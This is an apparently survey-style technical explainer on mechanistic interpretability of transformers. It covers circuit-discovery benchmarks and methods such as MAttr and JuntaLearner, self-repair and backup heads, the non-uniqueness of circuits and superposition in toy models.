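The results below are for GPT-2 Small on indirect objects, from Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*:

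| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, average as reference | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Edge attribution patching, resampling | 1.20 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Average of four methods' scores | 2.43 | 0.03 |

Resampling does much better than averaging here, at least partly because the benchmark itself uses resampling. The other three methods score similarly on CMD but differ widely on CPR. A circuit can score above 1, outperforming the model it is supposed to explain, if it omits components that work against the correct answer. This raises its CPR.

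MAttr led the official leaderboard in September 2026 with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for letting very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes offset failure at others. They also note that CPR gives most of its weight to large circuits, so even a random ranking scores about 0.25.

MAttr leads the benchmark's CPR ranking, but JuntaLearner's circuits match the model's behaviour more closely as measured by CMD. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan et al.) compared the circuits from its own method, JuntaLearner, with MAttr's released circuits on the public test data. Over 12 combinations of model and task, the average CMD, where lower is better, was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. MAttr's higher CPR came mostly from overshooting the full model, although its circuits did recover the behaviour at smaller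 sizes.

The two methods also have different training goals. MAttr is trained to find a circuit that preserves the answer when everything outside it is corrupted, while JuntaLearner is trained to find one whose corruption destroys the answer. In a separate comparison on 15 model-task pairs, using one setting per model, removing JuntaLearner's circuits did more damage in 12 cases, but MAttr's circuits were more faithful in eight. Neither result implies the other, because components outside a faithful circuit may be able to do the same job.

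### From a subgraph to an explanation

The word "circuit" can mean a subgraph that ablation shows to matter, or a sequence of operations that someone can explain. ACDC, gradient methods and learned masks find only the first. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) says their main drawback is that they don't provide interpretations of the nodes, and Conmy and colleagues treat explanation as a separate step after the search. A circuit that scores better in the search is not necessarily a better starting point for explanation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size found by the same method. On one group of tasks, faithfulness measured by KL divergence ranked the worse circuit higher in 13 to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

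Wang and colleagues worked out the roles of the heads in the indirect-object circuit through additional experiments on attention patterns, copying, and the position and name signals. They then used these roles to predict the model's behaviour on new sentences. If the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They tried passages in which an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", comes between the trip to the store and John's gift, so that both names occur twice. The model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the increase. Knowing only which 26 heads were important would not have led the team to this test, although they acknowledged that someone could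 have thought of it without the circuit.

The explanation is still partial. In the altered passages, the inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original explanation does not cover. It also covers little of what the MLP layers do. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first left performance good, but ablating all of these together made the model unable to do the task.

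## When later components compensate for or erase earlier ones

Ablating a component changes the residual stream that every later component reads, and some of those components change their output as a result. The measured effect of the ablation therefore combines the loss of the component with these later changes.

Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of the correct token. This is its direct effect, which direct logit attribution estimates. When a researcher ablates the head, later heads add 1.5 more than before, so the logit falls by only 0.5. This is the head's total effect. The head looks important by one measure and minor by the other. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between them:

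self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5

Two different mechanisms can produce these numbers:

| | Head | Later components | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, normal run | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup, head ablated | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Erasure, normal run | 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Erasure, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a backup component takes over after the ablation, the head did supply 2 logits in the normal run, and ablation understates its role. If later components were already erasing most of the head's output in the normal run, direct logit attribution overstates its role. To tell the cases apart, an analyst has to examine what the later components do before and after the ablation.

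### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair in 2022, when they ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit. These heads copy the correct name to the output, yet ablating them reduced the logit difference by only 5%. The team repeated its path patching on the ablated model and identified the eight heads that now had the largest direct influence. In the intact model, four of these "backup" heads already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and two favoured the repeated name. They suspected that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages robustness.

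McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They ablated whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of input.

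When one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, a response called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the model's preferred token, lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers accounted for most of the response to early ablations, but by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from MLP layers.

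### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained one source of self-repair in detail. They studied head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
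3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

When the team ablated everything the head does except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for web text remained.

Copy suppression leads to self-repair because when an earlier head stops copying a name, the suppressing head has nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

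Backup heads respond in the opposite way to negative heads, attending less to a name that a name mover has already copied. When the name movers are removed, backup heads therefore attend to the name more and copy it more. Negative heads detect the copied name partly through its unembedding direction, but removing that direction from the name movers' signal barely changed most backup heads. No one has yet explained what signal the backup heads read.

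### Normalisation and erasing neurons

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair also occurs on ordinary text when a single head is ablated. They observed it in several model families, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes ablating a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

Part of the repair came from layer normalisation, which divides the final stream by a factor proportional to its length. Let S be this factor in the normal run and S′ the factor after ablation. The change in the correct token's logit, if no other component responds, is

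Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Heads that favour the same token tend to write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the stream. Dividing by a smaller number then enlarges everything that remains. If the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% rescaling has hidden more than half of the head's direct effect.

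Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They consider this figure rough because the share is unstable from token to token and they had to restrict it to between 0 and 100%.

They also traced the MLP response to individual neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a neuron that reads the head's output adds −0.7x, ablating the head removes both, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active compensating neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The compensating neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in directions that cancelled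 out, so these few neurons are only part of the MLP response.

The shares in these studies cannot be combined into one breakdown because the studies measured different things. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, McDougall and colleagues counted only attention heads on one task, and Rushing and Nanda measured normalisation as a share of the direct effect rather than the total repair.

### Erasure in normal runs

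Components may erase information even in an intact model, because space in the residual stream is scarce. In the middle of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to 1. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components free up space by reading information and writing its negative. Some neurons had output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights, and some heads attended mainly to the current token and had large negative eigenvalues in their OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that such components might delete information only under certain conditions.

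*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager et al., 2023) demonstrated erasure in a four-layer model. It used the projection ratio, a·b / ‖b‖², to measure how much of a vector b is present in a vector a. If a head writes b = (2, 0) and a later head writes a = (−1.8, 3), the ratio is −3.6/4 = −0.9, so the later head has removed 90% of the first head's output.

One head in the first layer wrote a vector that stayed in the stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads removed a median of 90.7% of it. To check that these heads were responding to the first-layer head, the team subtracted its output from what they copied. With this change, 91% of the vector remained in the stream after the third attention layer, compared with 12% in a normal run.

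This makes direct logit attribution misleading, because it credits the first head with its full output and the erasing heads with an opposing contribution. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent effect. Janiak and colleagues also wrote prompts that exploit the problem. The model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and direct logit attribution gives the first-layer head some of the credit. When the team fed that head unrelated text, its credit stayed the same, while other high-scoring heads were strongly affected. The head was therefore not using the context to promote "bottom", though it may still give the word a small constant push, since the cancellation is incomplete.

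Erasure is much more widespread in some newer models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of successive layers, counting an attention layer and its MLP layer as one. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two output vectors have the same length, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way. MLP layers did most of the correcting.

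In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%. It also depends directly on the earlier layer, because doubling that layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly.

The correction is selective. If a layer responds to a small change δ in its input by adding λδ to the stream, the stream then contains (1 + λ)δ, so λ = −1 means that the layer removes the change completely. Among the 50 directions most strongly present in the earlier layer's output, the values of λ clustered near −1 and 0.5, so the next layer erased some directions and strengthened others. These directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the output's variance. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes tentative features and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern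 cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

### Searching for circuits that have backups

A search that ablates one component at a time can miss a backup, which does nothing until the primary component fails. It can also underestimate the primary component's importance, because the backup compensates for its loss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, address the first problem by ablating each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set of primary heads. They rank candidates by how much the effect of ablating them grows once the primary heads are gone.

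With the three name movers as the primary set, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. Gong and colleagues then replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage their loss caused. The figure fell to about 40%, which is worse than chance. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. The method requires the analyst to already know the primary heads.

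JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced in October 2026, does not need this knowledge. It draws on a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so her throw seems to make no difference. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits, her throw matters again. JuntaLearner applies this idea to a transformer by corrupting some components while pinning later ones, called witnesses, to their original values. In the indirect-object circuit, ordinary patching gave the backup heads a score of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. Averaging over many choices of witnesses reversed the order, with 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

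Testing every combination of components and witnesses is impossible, so JuntaLearner learns which sets to test. It gives each head a trainable score, uses the scores to sample sets of heads, and corrupts each whole set, with or without witnesses. It then raises the scores of heads in the sets whose corruption does the most damage. The sets start large, to catch effects that appear only when several heads are corrupted at once, and shrink during training to separate the effects of individual heads.

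Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure necessity separately from faithfulness:

necessity = (m(M) − m(M \ C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, M \ C is the model with the circuit corrupted, and ∅ is the model with every head corrupted. A value of 1 means corrupting the circuit does as much damage as corrupting every head. A third measure, specificity, subtracts the average damage to other tasks, because a circuit can score highly on necessity just by containing heads that are necessary for every task.

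The table shows averages over 15 combinations of model and task, with extra weight on small circuits:

| Method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
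| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient estimates, but with one setting per model it barely beats exact patching of single heads. The top row reports whichever setting scored best, which makes JuntaLearner look better than it does with one setting per model. Witnesses contributed little. Pinning all of them lowered every score on GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B, and on Qwen3-1.7B it improved specificity but lowered the other two measures. Training on shrinking sets helped on all three models. On Llama-3.1-8B, JuntaLearner took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching.

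Rushing and Nanda suggested that single-head scores might be fairly reliable because a few heads matter far more than the rest, so the effect of removing one usually stands out even when the model partly compensates. The name movers are an exception because the model compensates almost completely for their removal.

### Why models repair themselves

There is little direct evidence that training selects for backup components. Dropout cannot be necessary for compensation, since the Chinchilla model compensates for ablated components and was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself might occasionally break components, which would favor backups.

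Much of self-repair looks like a by-product of other functions. Normalisation rescales the logits even when the ablated head is in the last layer and no other component can respond. Copy suppression curbs overconfidence in an intact model. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 makes GPT-2 Small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident.

Backup heads are harder to explain this way, because their contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda consider the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves a draft prediction held in the stream. Under this hypothesis, several heads can do the same job, and a later one does it only if an earlier one has not. In support, they found that backup heads sometimes move names on ordinary text with nothing ablated, and that these heads also began moving names on the indirect-object task when they received the earlier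 version of the stream that the name movers read. But previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis cannot describe every component.

Ablation also adds to the compensation by creating activations that no real input might produce. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, normalisation amplified the remaining logits in 91% of cases when the head's output was resampled, 99% when it was replaced with the average and 100% when it was replaced with zero. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing normalisation, patching single paths or avoiding zero ablation. These precautions do not remove the backup heads' response, and Gong and colleagues found that freezing normalisation made the backup heads easier to identify.

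## Whether the circuit found is the only one

A backup head takes over after an ablation, but several parts of a model can also do the same job at once with nothing ablated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a case in Llama-2 7B, where several circuits write the answer simultaneously during step-by-step reasoning. A search could return any of them. Two searches can also return different circuits for reasons unrelated to redundancy, such as different search settings or prompts.

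### Two faithful circuits with little in common

A circuit C is faithful within a tolerance ε if

score(C) ≥ score(full model) − ε

The overlap of two circuits is the number of edges they share, divided by the number of edges in at least one of them:

overlap(C₁, C₂) = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

The circuit for a behaviour is not unique if two different circuits are both faithful within ε. This matters little if the two circuits differ by only a few edges, but it matters a great deal if their overlap is close to 0.

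Suppose heads A and B each read the input and add 2 to the correct token's lead over its rival, so the full model's lead is 4. The graph has four edges, two through each head. Keeping only A's edges or only B's gives a lead of 2 and the right answer, so both circuits are perfectly accurate even though they share no edges. Both would fail a test based on the size of the lead, because each reproduces only half of it. But if the model also has a third head that subtracts 2, its full lead is 2, and each circuit matches it exactly without including the third head.

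### Searching for dissimilar circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such pairs in GPT-2 Small. They trained a mask over the model's roughly 32,500 edges, setting everything outside the circuit to zero. The training objective rewarded correct answers, few edges, and failure of the task when the circuit was removed. After finding one circuit R, they searched again with an added penalty proportional to

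Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in R

where σ(lₑ) is the current probability of keeping edge e. The second search therefore avoids edges that the first one chose.

On the indirect-object task, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both produced the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Across nine tasks, the overlap ranged from 4.1% to 11%, and accuracies were above 91%. The circuits from twenty searches on the indirect-object task had only 11 edges in common.

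The penalty explains part of the low overlap. Without it, two searches from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%, though only 20 edges were common to all 20 such searches. The circuits also differ more in their edges than in their nodes. The pair shared 64% of their nodes, but each used about 70% of all nodes, so two random selections of that size would have shared about 54%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid circuits, and that the alternatives are active in the intact model. The evidence does not establish the second claim. When they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, although about 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. In the example with heads A and B, the other route would have kept working. Either both circuits need the 96 edges they share, or the edges outside the second circuit interfere with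 it. A search with 32,500 switches to set may also assemble a working subgraph that the intact model does not rely on.

### A circuit with three edges

An extreme case suggests how that could happen. The team intersected many circuits, pruned the result, and found a chain of three edges that gets 86.7% of the indirect-object sentences right. The chain runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output.

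Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. In this circuit, nothing reaches its queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every position. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower John's logit more. If this reading is right, the circuit gets the answer from how often each name occurs, whereas the name movers in the intact model get it by attending to "Mary".

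Cutting any one of the three edges in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. This is odd because the first cut already breaks the chain. With all three edges barred, the search found no circuit above 80% accuracy on the whole task, but it found sparse, accurate circuits once the team split the sentences by the order of the names. Whether the three edges count as essential therefore depends on how broadly the researcher defines the task.

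### How much the residual stream explains

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, based on the residual stream being a sum:

1. Treat the model as linear near its normal run. Each component that a circuit keeps then adds a fixed list of numbers to the outputs on the test prompts.
2. A circuit's effect is the sum of its components' lists. Divide the space of possible sums into cells of width δ.
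3. If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must fall into the same cell, so their outputs differ by at most δ. With enough circuits per cell, some pair also has a low overlap.
4. If the preferred token leads by a wide enough margin, a difference of δ cannot change the prediction.

The guarantee is weak for a model of realistic size. The proof counts each head and MLP layer as one component, so GPT-2 Small has 156 components and 2¹⁵⁶, or about 10⁴⁷, possible circuits. If each output number could fall into only ten cells, 47 output numbers would have about as many combinations of cells as there are circuits, and the argument would no longer guarantee that two circuits match. The counting also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, while their agreement with the full model is an assumption of the theorem.

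Networks without a residual stream have the same problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of a circuit determine a unique explanation. They called this "identifiability", a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. They used plain MLPs small enough to check every possible circuit.

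XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network that computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons contained 85 circuits that each computed it perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as a network of logic gates. A circuit can have several interpretations because an analyst has to decide which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. With a threshold of 0.3 the neuron computes OR, and with a threshold of 0.7 it computes AND.

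The count treats any difference in edges as a new circuit, so many of the 85 may be close variants. Still, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when the team trained a network on up to four logic gates at once, presumably because less of its capacity was unused. Language models perform far more tasks than that, but they are also far larger, so these experiments do not establish which effect is stronger in them. The experiments show, however, that a network can have multiple explanations without an additive stream.

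### Disagreement caused by the search

Some variation comes from the method alone. The order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer doesn't correspond to anything in the model. When Chen and colleagues changed only this order, the resulting indirect-object circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run.

How much the circuits overlap also depends on the objective. When Edge Pruning scored circuits only on the task, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the figure was 34%. Many of the alternatives therefore pass only because the test doesn't measure most of what the model outputs.

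*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared two ways of scoring components, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), on the same prompts. RelP replaces EAP-IG's averaged gradient with a signal that conserves credit from layer to layer. The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

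### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani mainly asked whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task (consistency) and differs from the circuits of other tasks (specificity). They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of nodes as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of these.

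Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

| Nodes | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
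| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers recur reliably from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task nearly as much as ablating its own. Circuits of neurons are more specific to their task, though few of the same neurons appear across examples.

The first result partly reflects the choice of nodes. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP layers, so a circuit made of a tenth of its components has 23. MLP layers made up more than 90% of EAP-IG's circuits in the Gemma models, so these circuits contain most of the model's MLP layers and little else. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Each MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a layer but use different neurons in it. Addition was an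 exception. Ablating the components in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Li and Subramani found overlapping circuits even for tasks as different as addition and science questions. This makes shared components weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than earlier researchers often took them to be.

### One task, several mechanisms

A circuit search usually averages its scores over a whole dataset and returns one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the examples rely on different mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with entity-binding questions, which require the model to recall which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the box circuit had 0.12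 on addition. A circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 and 0.70 on the two tasks, at least as good as the separate circuits on their own tasks. Almost all its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. Its high faithfulness therefore did not show that it combined two mechanisms.

They then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within single tasks. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first of several objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A one-way result may mean that one mechanism includes the other. Some failures may also be due to the circuit search, since the noise threshold came from resampling the test prompts and not the prompts used to find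 the circuits.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. Its method, ACC++, starts from a head's attention to a particular token. It splits what earlier components wrote to the residual stream into pieces along the singular directions of the head's QK matrix, then removes the most influential pieces until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed pieces become the circuit's edges, so each edge specifies a direction in that stream as well as the two components it connects.

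In GPT-2 Small, the indirect-object circuits formed two clusters, depending on whether the answer was the first or second name in the sentence, while in Pythia-160M they clustered by wording. Both GPT-2 clusters use name mover head 9.9, but different signals steer its attention. When the answer comes second, several heads mark it with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 passed a statistical test of whether their description fitted.

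This variation does involve the shared stream, because one head can receive different signals through it from the same earlier components. A circuit diagram that shows only the components would look the same in both cases. The team found a similar pattern in the multilingual model mGPT, which reused heads across four languages but partly with language-specific signals. Other signals can be shared between languages. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that Gemma 2B uses the same direction in English and Spanish to represent whether a subject is singular or plural.

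### A circuit with no small core

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes a behaviour that no small set of heads fully reproduces. The prompts pair short sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and end with an unlabelled sentence. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 "writer" heads store the class of each sentence at its label. At the end of the prompt, about 90 "reader" heads attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy those labels. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the logit of the most recent label, which the reader heads would otherwise favour.

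The score is the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. The researchers kept a set of heads and the late MLP layers, and replaced the outputs of all the remaining heads at the final position with their values on a similar prompt. Earlier positions ran normally, so this tests how the model reads the stored information, not how it stores it.

A circuit of 79 of the model's 1,152 heads kept about 60% of the full model's margin. Adding 110 heads from a separate search, which used meaningful words as labels, produced a circuit that exceeded the full model's margin by 0.89 nats for common made-up labels such as "foo" and by 1.26 nats for rarer ones. This larger circuit overshoots because the later-layer heads it leaves out oppose the answer on balance, so it too differs from the full model. The results also depended on the reference values used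 as replacements. When these were averages over ordinary text, an earlier version of the circuit did no better than random heads.

No single head was necessary. Ablating the most important one lowered the margin by 0.14 nats, while ablating 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74. This is partly because no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. With the rarer labels, ablating 17 of the 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the other three recovered only about half of that. The 17 ablated readers must also carry information that the other three lack.

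A small circuit can still produce the right label, because that requires only a positive margin. If the indirect-object task also depends on a large population, some of the dissimilar circuits that Chen and colleagues found may be different samples from that population. The problem may be worse in larger models. As Qwen3 models increased from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the largest reader's share of the margin fell from 22% to 15%.

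### Replies to non-uniqueness

One response is to use stricter tests. Edge Pruning's circuits became more alike when they had to match the whole output distribution, and Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a causal justification for every component left out. Choosing the smallest circuit is less convincing, since a difference of one node is a poor reason to prefer one algorithm to another. Sparsity also did not single out one explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues.

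Another response is to narrow the task. Rai and colleagues group examples by which edges matter for them and find a circuit for each group. The grouping perfectly separated examples from different tasks. Among the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed in both directions, it produced clearly distinct circuits for four and a weaker difference for one, while random grouping produced a difference for two. For the other pairs, grouping was not consistently better than chance.

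Averaging over many circuits reduces noise from the search but can combine different mechanisms, as happened with the mixed datasets. Franco and colleagues avoid this by choosing from each cluster the circuit that is closest on average to the others. Li and Subramani raise the possibility of "soft" circuits, whose membership varies with the input.

Researchers can also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Any faithful circuit may be enough to predict the model's answers on similar prompts, but a researcher who wants to remove a behaviour has to find every route that supports it.

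## Superposition, or more features than dimensions

The circuits discussed so far consist mostly of whole heads and layers. Explaining what these components communicate to each other requires smaller units, and the residual stream has too few dimensions to give each unit its own. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons of 25 MLP layers have already written to the stream, or 25 × 4 = 100 neurons per dimension, and just as many have yet to read from it. Elhage and colleagues inferred in 2021 that the layers must be communicating in superposition. They expected the stream's activations to be unusually hard to interpret, which was a major reason for studying virtual weights instead.

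This argument rests only on a count of neurons, many of which may be redundant or irrelevant to most later layers. Showing that a network stores more features than it has dimensions requires a network whose features are known.

### A network with known features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on features they had made up. The input x lists the values of n features. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses x into a vector h with only m dimensions, then tries to reconstruct it:

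h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i, and the model reads the feature back along the same direction. The loss is the squared error, weighted by feature importance.

The model had 5 dimensions in which to represent 20 features. When every feature was always active, it gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU kept only the top five at every level of sparsity.

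The simplest case has two features in one dimension, stored as h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU(h) recovers x₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers x₂, unless both are active. If each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, both are active with probability p², which is tiny for rare features. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that this readout captures nearly all of each feature's variance when p is small, while the best linear readout captures half of it for every p. A researcher using a linear probe (a linear readout fitted to labelled examples) can therefore underestimate what a layer with a ReLU could extract.

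### Five features in two dimensions

When five equally important features were each active 5% of the time, the two-dimensional model arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. For directions of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them. This is 0.31 for neighbours, which are 72° apart, and −0.81 for the others, which are 144° apart. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readings before the bias and ReLU are

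Wᵀh = (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

The ReLU removes the two negative readings. A bias of −0.31 would also remove the two false positives, but it would reduce feature 1's reading to 0.69. Longer vectors can compensate for this. A length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45 give exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), but then a feature with value 0.5 reads as only 0.28. The trained models had a slight negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

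Two active features can cause a worse error. With unit vectors and no bias, features 1 and 3 together produce the readings

Wᵀh = (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50)

Feature 2 has the strongest reading even though it is inactive. No decoder could correct this, because feature 2 alone with a value of 0.62 would produce the same h. The arrangement works only because inputs with more than one active feature are uncommon. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, about one in ten of the inputs with any active feature has more than one.

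Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. In the pentagon this is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at values that correspond to regular shapes, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. The team suspected that this neat geometry was at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

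The model tended to give orthogonal directions to features that occur together and to let features that never occur together interfere. This fits the earlier suggestion that cars and dogs can share neurons in InceptionV1 because they seldom appear in the same picture.

### Noise in a stream of 768 dimensions

Overlaps are much smaller in a stream as wide as GPT-2 Small's, where two random directions typically overlap by only 1/√768, or about 0.036, in either direction. Suppose a component reads one direction while 20 other features are active, each with strength 1. Their overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, leaving typical noise of

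√(20/768) ≈ 0.16

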